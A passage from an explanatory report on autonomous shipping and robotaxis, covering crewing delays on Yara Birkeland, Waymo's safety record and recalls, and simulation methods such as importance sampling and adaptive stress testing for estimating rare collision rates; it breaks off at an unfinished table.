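Knut Midtsian, who works on Yara Birkeland for Yara, cites unfinished technology, saying that "development of robust technical solutions has taken longer than expected". By "robust" he could mean able to handle fog and gusts, but he could equally mean a docking system that works every time on a calm day. According to the Kongsberg feature, safety in busy waters has to be good enough before the crew leaves. Difficult traffic also counts among the rare and severe conditions, but it is a different problem from weather, and neither company has published results showing how well the software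 copes with either.

The ship's own record is also short. By its second anniversary it had made 175 voyages and moved 21,826 containers. That averages 125 containers per voyage on a ship that holds 120, so Yara presumably counts a round trip as one voyage. At an hour each way, the ship was under way for about 350 hours. Even if the software had steered the whole time without a failure, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate as high as one every 117 hours.

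Unproven performance is a well-supported reason for keeping a crew, but nobody has documented that storms or fog caused the delay. A regulator could reasonably refuse permission based on those 350 hours without knowing what the weather was like.

### Missing rules

Yara attributes the crew of three to "regulatory issues", and Midtsian adds that "no regulations exist". In *Greener, smarter and safer shipping through autonomy*, slides by Massterly's chief operating officer, Holm, list what the company and its partners still had to settle: acceptance criteria for autonomous sailing, the rules of the country where a ship is registered, local permits and insurance.

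This must have slowed the work, since engineers can't easily design to a standard that doesn't exist. But the lack of rules isn't a ban, and Yara Birkeland sails entirely within Norway, where the national maritime authority can decide when the crew may leave. The Norwegian subsea survey company Reach Subsea now has two uncrewed vessels at sea, one in the North Sea and one in Australian waters. According to *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026), the company had to convince the authorities that its control was at least as good as on a crewed vessel.

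Reach had an easier case to make because its first vessel is only 24 metres long, inspects the seabed, and is controlled by a shore crew with a full view of that one vessel. Cargo operators want a shore crew to watch several ships and leave most of the navigating to software, which requires much more trust in it.

In Japan, the second test case, ships have already met the country's inspection standards but still carry crews. Rules for navigation systems can exist for years before there are rules for ships without crews. The Japanese standards let software navigate a crewed ship, and *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation* notes that fully autonomous ships will need further legislation.

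Midtsian says the technical solution comes first, and the company then has to document its reliability before the authorities can approve it. This suggests why it is hard to separate regulatory obstacles from a lack of evidence. If the evidence is too weak for approval, the company experiences this as a regulatory delay.

### Mooring and loading

A ship that steers itself to the quay still has to be tied up. On Yara Birkeland's second anniversary, people were still mooring the ship by hand while Yara tested robotic mooring arms. In Aasen's feature, the arms already moor the ship by themselves, but Yara's account is more specific, and the company has no reason to understate its progress.

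The technology is still developing. MacGregor, which makes the arms, plans a live test of a system derived from them on an inland vessel at Antwerp on 21 October 2026, according to its *From Concept to Reality* (2026). MacGregor's autonomous crane has an even shorter record. ETP Logistics' *SEAMLESS demonstrates solutions for autonomous maritime logistics* (2026) reports that a June demonstration in Norway showed how the crane can load and unload autonomously, but MacGregor says it has validated the crane in simulation.

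Manual mooring is a good reason to have someone at each end of the trip, but it doesn't explain why a navigator has to be on the bridge for the hour in between. A company could in principle put mooring staff aboard only at the quay. Loading is an even weaker reason to carry a crew, because Yara has an automated crane on its own quay and the ASKO ships carry trailers that tractors can pull on and off.

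### The pandemic and the money

The pandemic may account for some of Yara Birkeland's late start in 2022, but not for the crew still being aboard four years later. The pandemic interrupted construction in 2020, between the hull's launch in Romania and its arrival in Norway for fitting out, when the project had already lost two years. When Yara took delivery, Maritime Danmark's *Yara har taget levering af Yara Birkeland* called the ship slightly delayed, partly because of the virus.

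Small savings might also have made removing the crew less urgent. In Holm's presentation, autonomy is expected to save wages, crew quarters and the systems that support them, and to free space for cargo. Most of these savings depend on removing the whole crew. Going from three people to two saves one salary, but the ship still needs crew quarters. The three older Japanese ships already have cabins, so removing their crews would not save the cost of building them.

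Moving a job ashore doesn't remove the salary either. When Holm gave the presentation, Massterly employed 15 officers and technicians and planned to move their positions to the control room. The saving comes from sharing these staff between ships, as Massterly now does with its chief engineer.

Yara gets much of what it wanted from the ship even with people aboard. The ship takes trucks off the road, and Jon Sletten, an adviser on the project, says that it saves money on every container but that the investment will take a very long time to pay back. He thinks the publicity makes up for that. Yara could therefore plausibly wait to remove the crew, but none of the companies gives poor savings as a reason for the delay. A shortage of seafarers is a reason to remove crews sooner. SINTEF cites a 2021 forecast that the world would be short of about 89,000 officers by 2026.

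### Crews as part of the method

Many people in the industry would not see a crew aboard as a sign of failure. Pål André Eriksen of Kongsberg Maritime says the company has to prove each step towards crewless ships before taking the next. The Nippon Foundation (2026) calls its mix of ferries, container ships and vehicle carriers "a deliberate measure" to gather varied data, including on how crews and software work together. Japan's transport ministry plans to analyse that data as it prepares for full commercial use around 2030.

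Seafarers have asked for much the same thing. Comments from Norwegian officers in Tu.no's *12 grunner til at sjøfolk har lav tillit til selvkjørende skip* include calls for long pilot periods with people aboard, gradual introduction and critical assessment by competent outsiders.

Keeping the crew aboard is surely the right way to manage the risk. The companies could have met their dates by taking the crew off an unproven ship, and they or their regulators deserve credit that this didn't happen. The forecasts were wrong because they were based on the assumption that proving the system would take about as long as building it.

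The same distinction matters for claims about who is ahead. Mitsuyuki Unno of the Nippon Foundation says that Japan has "a two-lap lead on other countries" in autonomous navigation. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026) calls Genbu the first ship at Level 4 on a regular cargo route, based on the Foundation's own research. Japan has a strong case on certification and on the length and variety of its routes. But Yara Birkeland had been carrying cargo for nearly four years when Genbu started, and Norway has gone further in reducing crews. Its cargo ships are down to crews of two or three, while Genbu's planners are still working towards six.

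Japan's longer routes could let it gather evidence faster than Norway. At two and a half round trips a week, Yara Birkeland spends about 260 hours a year under way. If the Hokuren Maru No. 2 makes its 1,600-kilometre round trip twice a week at 20 knots, it spends about 4,500. If both routes have fog 2% of the time, the Norwegian ship would spend about 5 hours a year in fog and the Japanese ship about 90. Those 90 hours would test the software only if the ship's officers left it in control in fog.

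## What driverless cars in service have shown about rare conditions

Driverless taxis have operated far more than autonomous ships. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American fleet and reports 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, most of them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Its record should therefore be the best test so far of whether mileage alone can show how a vehicle copes with rare conditions.

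### The crash record

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. It compares them with police-reported crashes of human-driven passenger vehicles in the same counties. Dense districts have more crashes, so Waymo weights the human crash rate by where its cars drive. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who caused them.

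| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%, but even 85% is a large reduction. An earlier peer-reviewed paper used the same methods over 56.7 million miles and, according to Waymo, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. All of this is Waymo's own research, but the crash reports are public, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that two independent analyses also found the cars safer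 than human drivers.

Waymo's mileage doesn't yet support a claim about deaths, and the company doesn't make one. Its total is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths over that distance, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. At the national rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have one death or none about a fifth of the time, by chance.

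The miles were also driven in a limited set of conditions. The comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too little on freeways, and analysts caution that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities gets much snow. The data include driving in rain, but Waymo doesn't give a separate crash rate for it. Such a rate would be hard to compare with that of human drivers, because the human mileage figures are annual averages that don't show how far people drove in the rain.

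Waymo suspends service in severe weather, which biases the comparison slightly in its favour because people keep driving and their crashes count towards the human average. The effect on the overall figures is probably small. But the table provides almost no evidence about safety in severe weather, and none about safety in snow.

### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. When its software has low confidence, a car may also send a remote agent a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits for a reply.

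Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline of the San Francisco power outages. The first lights failed at about noon, and for five hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark intersections, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Nine minutes earlier, the mayor had texted Waymo's chief executive that one of the cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

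Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve it. The count includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates how often cars had trouble at dark traffic lights.

Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, or about 11 a minute over eleven hours. It later told a city hearing that about 70 people at a time assist its whole fleet (CBS News, *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*). If every crossing had taken a minute of one person's time, 11 of those 70 people could have handled the average load, but the requests came in a burst. A car waiting for an answer also holds up the cars behind it. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing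 for Stanford CIS, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff might have to free them in a particular order.

As in the ten-ship example, one shared cause made many cars request help at once. CBS News reports a second shared cause, which is that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. In its filing, Waymo blames the number of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. The difference matters because extra staff can clear a backlog of requests but can't help a car that has lost its connection.

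Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Testing one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed the problem. Koopman, who made the heavy-tail argument, called the stalls a failure of operational management rather than of software, according to Fortune (2025). That description fits the software that drives the car, but the rule that makes a car wait for a person was also designed, and it failed with a larger fleet in a larger power cut.

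The company has since added an alarm for sudden rises in requests for help with dark traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. Both are good remedies for the next power cut, but they may do less for other events that stop many cars at once. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argues more broadly that federal rules should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

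### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for one of these buses, then drove on while the arm was still out. Waymo found the incident through its own monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 violations, one of them while a student was still in the road.

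The school bus violations came from a conflict between two rules. Waymo's cars were meant to yield to school buses, but the software was also designed not to hold up priority vehicles, which included school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that a car yielding to a bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on to get out of its way.

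The fault was in software that Waymo first released on 20 August 2025, so the more than 100 million miles driven before then couldn't have ruled it out. The timing probably made the fault harder to find, because few school buses run in the summer and the cars would have met few stopped ones while engineers prepared the release.

Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed a recall covering more than 3,000 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. (Such a recall is a formal notice of a defect, and the cars can stay in service while they get new software.) On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and asked a remote agent whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator.

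In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported violations came after it. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* quotes Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

These cases show that a crash table can miss a dangerous pattern of driving altogether. No car hit a child, so the violations don't appear in it. The cases don't show that Waymo is worse than people at stopping for buses, because nobody has published how many stopped buses either group meets, and without that their rates can't be compared. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus in January, five presumably had human drivers.

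### Flooded roads and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It slowed, then drove into the water, which carried it into a creek. Crews recovered it four days later. Another empty car had needed rescuing from high water in the same city on 4 April, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

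The fault affected all 3,791 recalled vehicles, which used the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system. On faster roads, the software could detect standing water and slow the vehicle without stopping it. Waymo hasn't publicly explained this choice. One possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is dangerous, and most water on roads is shallow enough to drive through. Judging depth is difficult because a shallow puddle and a flooded dip can look much the same on the surface, and a company that drives mostly in dry cities gets few chances to learn to tell them apart.

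On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where its cars could go in bad weather. It was still developing a full remedy in May, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several Waymos stalled in traffic in November when heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Stalling is safer than driving into a creek, but a stalled car blocks a road that others may need to escape the flood.

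Closed freeways remained a problem for longer. At least 13 times in the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars drove onto freeways closed for roadworks, six times in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving in May and filed a recall in June. In November, California barred its cars from freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and Waymo halted freeway service nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company then filed two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one after a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly blocked the officer from view. Both recalls cover all 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls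 On The Same Day*.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | State of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | Newer software already installed |
| December 2025 | Over 3,000 | Passed stopped school buses | Installed, but NHTSA is examining whether it worked |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Drove into floodwater on faster roads | Weather limits at once, full remedy still to come in May |
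| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed freeway construction zones | Freeway driving restricted while engineers worked on a fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | Unfinished, with freeway service halted |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responded wrongly to police directing traffic | Installed by 6 November |

School buses, roadworks and police officers are common on American roads, and Waymo's engineers had surely thought of all three. They seem to have missed details, such as a bus that the software classifies the car as obstructing, or an officer who disappears behind something. Such details can be combined in almost endless ways, which is some evidence for Koopman's heavy-tail argument. The evidence is limited because a recall list includes only the problems that regulators noticed or cameras recorded, and omits how often each one occurs.

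### Rain, snow and days off

Severe weather changes where Waymo operates from day to day, in effect shrinking its ODD when the forecast worsens. Waymo paused its San Francisco service on Christmas Day 2025 because of a flash-flood warning, and it paused its San Antonio service after the April floods. Since then it has refined its rules for intense rain by keeping cars out of areas where flash floods might occur, according to *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters* (Ferrell, 2026).

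Keeping cars in the depot during storms is sensible, but it means operators learn slowly how the cars handle conditions such as flooded streets. Forecasts miss some bad weather, so some cars will still be out with passengers when it arrives, in conditions the fleet has rarely driven in.

Snow is a larger step, and Waymo has plans for snowy cities such as Chicago. The company has tested in snowy places, including upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, with trained people at the wheel. These tests let engineers collect images of buried lane markings and snow-covered cars before anyone depends on the software. The next step is to let the cars drive themselves in light snow and widen the limits as the evidence grows, pausing the service when snow exceeds those limits.

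A simple calculation shows why dry miles transfer so poorly. The distance a car needs to brake to a halt is

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and μ is the grip between tyre and road. At 30 miles per hour, a car on dry asphalt with a μ of 0.7 stops in about 13 metres. On packed snow with a μ of 0.2, it needs about 46 metres. To stop in 13 metres on that snow, it would have to drive at 16 miles per hour. Software that has learned from millions of dry miles how large a gap is safe would therefore be wrong by a factor of more than three, even if it saw everything perfectly. Engineers know this formula and can build it in, but the car still has to estimate μ for a road it hasn't touched yet.

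### Would a larger model cope better?

Some engineers instead conclude from the recalls that fixing rare cases one at a time will never end, and that cars need a larger model trained on broader data. Before the model steers a car, its training data would include huge amounts of text, images and video, with examples of floods, traffic police and overturned lorries. It might then work out what to do in a scene that no one prepared it for, as people do.

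A rolling roadblock is a good test of this idea. A police car weaves slowly across every lane of a freeway with its lights on, to hold traffic back from a hazard ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes a Waymo that tried to drive past the police car. Hogan had never heard of the practice when he first encountered it, but he slowed down and stayed behind, because the weaving obviously meant that drivers shouldn't pass. The larger models are supposed to supply the general knowledge that helped him.

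There is some evidence that reasoning helps driving models in difficult cases. Nvidia reported in 2025 that Alpamayo-R1, a driving model that reasons in words before choosing a path, planned up to 12% more accurately in such cases than a version that only predicted the path. Larger versions of the model also did better than smaller ones. The small harbour experiment by Christensen and colleagues gave similar evidence for boats.

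Waymo has published a benchmark for testing driving models in rare situations, the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving. Its 4,021 recorded segments show situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. A model takes camera images as input and proposes a path, which is scored by how close it is to the paths human raters preferred. This is a fair way to test which of two models proposes better paths in the same unusual scenes, and without it the argument about larger models would be mostly speculation.

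Results on these 4,021 scenes are a much weaker guide to how safe a car would be. Even if a model made no dangerous choices in any of them, by the rule of three it could still fail in about one in 1,340 such scenes. If a car meets a scene like these every 100 miles, that allows a failure every 134,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's comparison have a serious crash about once every 4.8 million miles, which is 36 times as far, although most of the model's failures wouldn't seriously injure anyone.

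The other cars in the recordings also don't react to a model's mistakes, such as braking late, so a small error never grows into a large one. The recordings include only scenes that somebody recognised as unusual, which leaves out the cases nobody has noticed.

Testing one car in one scene also can't show what happens when a whole fleet needs human help at the same moment. A Waymo would probably have passed a benchmark that included a dark traffic light, since the cars crossed thousands of them in San Francisco. The trouble there came from hundreds of cars relying on the same small group of people. A better model might help by reducing the number of requests those people receive.

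### What carries over to ships

The largest difference between driverless cars and autonomous ships is fleet size. Waymo's total distance driven rose from just over 220 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, or nearly 4 million miles a week. At an average of 15 miles per hour, that is about 260,000 hours a week. The Hokuren Maru No. 2, at roughly 4,500 hours a year, would need about 58 years to match one week of Waymo's driving. Waymo is still discovering new problems even with that much driving, so shipping companies can't expect to find theirs by waiting for them to occur in service.

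Autonomous ships also lack a good comparison with human crews. Police reports and traffic counts let Waymo estimate how often people crash on the same streets. A similar estimate for a cargo route would require knowing how many hours crewed ships spend there in fog and how often they nearly collide.

Cars can usually stop, which is probably one reason why so many of these failures caused embarrassment rather than injury. Waymo could tell its cars to pull over and then have them return in groups. A ship can't pull over, so waiting for an answer can itself put it in danger. Ships that share a remote help desk face almost the same problem as cars that do. Tests of a remote operations centre should have many ships call at once while some of the links are down, and should include an operator who gives a wrong answer.

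Updates are the other advantage of a road fleet. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* notes that Waymo owns its cars and could restrict all of them on the day one drove into a flood. The school bus fix took eight weeks from the first event the company found through monitoring. Shipping companies could also send new limits by satellite within hours. A car can respond to a new weather limit by going back to the depot, but a ship that receives one during a storm still has to get through the storm and may be days from port.

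## Searching for rare failures in simulation

Shipping companies can't wait for rare failures to turn up in service, but they can search for them in simulation, where collisions do no harm and testers can choose the weather. The simulator models the ship, the waves, the sensors and the other vessels, and the navigation software steers the simulated ship as it would a real one. But most encounters at sea are uneventful, so a simulator that generates situations as often as they really occur spends nearly all its time on routine ones.

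### The cost of plain random simulation

Suppose a fraction p of encounters end in a collision. A tester runs n simulated encounters, drawing weather and traffic as often as they occur at sea, and counts k collisions. The estimate of p is then k/n. On average k equals np, and its standard deviation is about √(np) when p is small. Dividing the second by the first gives

relative error ≈ √(np) / np = 1 / √(np).

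For an error of 10%, np has to be 100, so the tester needs to see about 100 collisions. If p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. The estimate will still be off by more than 10% about a third of the time. To be 95% sure of staying within 10%, the tester needs about 384 million runs.

If an encounter lasts 20 minutes and the simulator runs a hundred times faster than real time, 100 million runs take 38 years on one processor, or two weeks on a thousand. A company might accept that once, but it would have to repeat the runs after every major software update. Some simulators are much slower. *Charting the Course*, a paper by Royal Navy engineer Oliver on testing autonomous vessels by computer, describes a British testing service that runs in real time because its simulator was mainly meant for training seafarers. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one processor 3,800 years.

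### Importance sampling on one encounter

With importance sampling, the tester draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur at sea, then corrects for it. If P(x) is the probability of conditions x at sea and q(x) is their probability in the simulator, each collision counts as P(x)/q(x) of a collision:

p ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all runs that end in a collision.

A storm that the simulator draws 1,000 times too often therefore counts for a thousandth.

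Suppose a tester simulates a single crossing encounter on a sheltered coastal route and varies only the wave height. The significant wave height averages 0.5 metres and exceeds h metres with probability e^(−2h). The autonomous ship avoids the other ship in waves of up to 6.9 metres and hits it in higher waves, but the tester doesn't know this. The true probability of a collision is e^(−13.8), or about one in a million.

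The tester draws heights uniformly from 0 to 10 metres. The real probability density at height h is 2e^(−2h) and the simulated one is 1/10, so a run at height h has a weight of 20e^(−2h).

| Wave height | Weight of the run | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.7 | Ships pass safely |
| 4 m | 0.007 | Ships pass safely |
| 7 m | 1/60,000 | Collision |
| 9 m | 1/3,300,000 | Collision |

About 280 of 900 runs end in a collision. Their weights add up to about 0.0009, and dividing by 900 gives a collision probability, p, of about one in a million. A run's squared contribution averages 10p², so the variance per run is 9p² and the relative error of the estimate after n runs is 3/√n. A relative error of 10% therefore takes 900 runs instead of 100 million.

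This saving depends on the tester having a good idea of which conditions are dangerous. The simulator must be able to sample every condition in which the ship could fail, although leaving out waves above 10 metres does little harm here because they account for only 0.2% of the collision probability. But if the tester sampled only waves of 8 to 10 metres, every run would end in a collision and the estimated collision probability would be too low by a factor of nine.

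A failure in conditions where the tester doesn't expect one is worse. Suppose the software also hits the other ship once in 100,000 encounters, regardless of wave height, because of a fault in matching radar echoes to camera images. The true probability of a collision is then eleven times as high, but 900 runs have less than a 1% chance of including such a fault, so the tester would almost certainly still report one in a million.

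The correction also becomes less reliable as the tester exaggerates more conditions at once, because the weights multiply. If exaggerating one irrelevant condition raises the number of runs needed by half, exaggerating twenty independent ones multiplies it by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

### Feng's experiment with critical moments

This problem is severe for a car on a busy road because every nearby driver makes a new choice many times a minute. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes a further difficulty for neural networks: dangerous events are so rare among all possible events that a network gets very little to learn from.

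In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues tackled both problems by changing the traffic only at critical moments. They trained a network to decide when a simulated car near the one under test should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Otherwise, the surrounding cars drove as people do in recorded traffic. During training, the team discarded every moment with no risk of a crash, which on a two-lane highway was 99.78% of the time steps.

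The tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of 400 metres in ordinary simulated traffic on that highway, and about once in 310 drives in the trained traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the experiment, as did the rates for each type of crash. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 91,000 tests on average in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million needed in ordinary traffic. The random-simulation formula also gives 190 million, at 90% confidence. The reduction was similar at a busy German roundabout, and about 940 times for drives of 25 kilometres.

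Feng and colleagues then put a real car running open-source driving software on two test tracks in Michigan and surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after about 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. They calculated that ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

The experiment showed that training can make crashes steadily more frequent and still produce an estimate of the crash rate that is too low. This happened with one training method because the network had learned to cause some crashes very well but not others.

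By "unbiased", the researchers mean that their estimate agrees on average with their simulation of ordinary traffic, which could still differ from real roads. They varied the other vehicles and the road layout but left out weather, which they say the method could include, given enough data. Adding weather would be most of the work in applying the method to ships in fog and high waves.

### Subset simulation

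Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001 for problems in structural engineering. The tester approaches the rare failure through a series of less rare events. If F₁ is a fairly close pass, F₂ a closer one and so on until F₆ is a collision, then

p = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F₆ given F₅).

If each of the six factors is 0.1, the product is one in a million.

The tester might start with 5,000 ordinary encounters and find that the closest tenth pass within 1 nautical mile. The tester then makes the next batch by slightly varying those 500, for example with higher waves or a later turn by the other vessel. The tester favors variations that are more likely at sea and rejects any in which the ships no longer pass within a mile. The closest tenth of this batch might pass within 0.7 miles, which becomes the next limit. The tester repeats the process until a tenth of the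 encounters in a batch are collisions.

With N runs per step, the squared relative error is about 6 × 0.9/(0.1N), or 54/N. Reducing the relative error to 10% therefore takes 5,400 runs per step, or about 32,000 in total. The real number is higher because variations on the same encounter resemble each other.

This method has a big advantage over importance sampling because the tester doesn't have to guess in advance where the danger is. But the tester does need a measure that shows when an encounter is getting closer to failure. If no close passes lead up to a failure, as when the software merges two fishing boats into one, the batches would move towards ordinary close passes and never reach the failure. Extreme value theory has a similar weakness, and it also requires extrapolation, which this method avoids by running the simulator all the way to a collision.

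### Adaptive stress testing

In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) distinguish between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, while importance sampling and subset simulation estimate the probability.

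Likelihood matters because a determined adversary can almost always cause a crash. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment. No software could avoid it, so finding it is of little use to an engineer. The method instead looks for the sequence of disturbances x₁ to x_T, such as gusts, sensor errors and moves by other vehicles, that maximises

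p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(x_T), provided the sequence ends in a failure.

A collision that requires one 1-in-1,000 turn by a fishing boat is ten million times more likely than one that requires ten independent mistakes, each with a 1-in-10 chance.

A learning program acts as the adversary, choosing a disturbance at each step of the simulation. Its score for each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, so adding the scores has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities. The program earns a bonus if the run ends in a failure; otherwise, it loses points in proportion to how far the vehicles missed each other. Over many runs, it first learns to cause failures and then searches for more likely ones.

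Researchers developed the method on ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still working on the system. They had prototypes of the software but couldn't see its internal state, so they let the learning program choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. Because the same seeds always produce the same events, the program could return to a promising moment by reusing the seeds that led to it.

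*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes how Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, in simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft. They counted a failure when two aircraft passed within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, and they reported the results to the developers. They also ran ACAS X alongside its predecessor, TCAS, to find cases where only the new system failed. A shipping company could compare each software update with the previous version in the same way.

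*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. Using a neural network, it found failures that were more likely to occur than those found with the original search. It left realistic sensor models to future work.

The probability of failure is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that end in failure, so it can be much higher than the probability of the most likely one. If 100,000 different sequences each had a probability of one in 100 billion, the total would be one in a million, and fixing any one of them would hardly reduce it. This is Koopman's heavy-tail argument again, and adaptive stress testing can't be used to determine whether it applies to ships.

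### Automated searches for ship collisions

In shipping, researchers first used the method on small passenger ferries. *Identification of Failure Modes in the Collision Avoidance System* (2022) applied it to one ferry. A later study used it to test an earlier version of the collision avoidance software on milliAmpere 2, a ferry that carried about 1,500 passengers across a canal in Trondheim, Norway, over three weeks in 2022. The software keeps the ferry on a fixed path and avoids other vessels only by changing speed.

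In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel used a learning program to cause collisions by steering the other vessels and adding errors to the ferry's estimates of their positions. Between 8% and 9% of several thousand simulations ended in a collision. Because the program was designed to produce collisions, this rate does not indicate how often the ferry would collide in service.

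At first, most of the collisions the search found involved a vessel ramming the stationary ferry. The researchers compared these to kamikaze attacks and changed the definition of failure to count collisions only if the ferry was moving. This is reasonable for judging the software's manoeuvres, but it also excludes cases where stopping was the mistake, for instance in front of a ship that couldn't turn away in time.

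Sitorus and colleagues published a larger search in November 2026. A ship with a simple collision-avoidance system met two others, each of which could change course up to five times. The learning program chose those changes and scored higher for smooth tracks than for abrupt ones. The avoidance system responded to only one threat at a time, a known weakness, by slowing down and turning to starboard.

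| Search and avoidance system | Cases out of 100 that ended in a collision |
|---|---|
| Trained against a ship that turns to starboard | 68 |
| Same search, ship now turns to port | 19 |
| Search retrained against both versions | 55 |

The third row suggests that most of the improvement between the first two rows came from using a search trained against the old version, rather than from turning to port. A company that reruns last year's search on this year's software could overstate its safety gains for the same reason. Retraining the search takes a lot of computing time, since the original took about five days on 64 processor cores.

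A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety. The researchers compared three learning algorithms on the same 100 cases. In one case, only the algorithm that performed worst overall found a collision, by sending a slow ship on a wide detour and then turning it sharply. The other two kept to straighter courses. All three were trained on these same cases, so their success on unfamiliar traffic is less certain.

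A search may also find many similar failures, and a thousand collisions could all result from one weakness. Beard and Baheri (2022) observe in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* that learned searches tend to keep exploiting failures they have already found and cover the rest poorly. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Situational Awareness for an Autonomous Passenger Ferry*, a master's thesis, found the method promising but left open whether it can find failures that nobody foresaw. In the study by Sitorus and colleagues, the weakness was known from the start.

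These searches are still very useful to software developers, because one realistic collision is enough to reveal a bug, however rare that collision is. A regulator deciding whether a ship is safe enough also needs to know how often failures would occur, which can't be determined from the number of failures found.

### When the simulator's assumptions are wrong

The sheltered-route example gave a collision probability of one in a million, with an error of 10%. That error covers only the random variation from sampling. The next table shows how the true probability changes if one of the simulator's assumptions is wrong.

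| Assumption in the simulator | Reality | True probability compared with the estimate |
|---|---|---|
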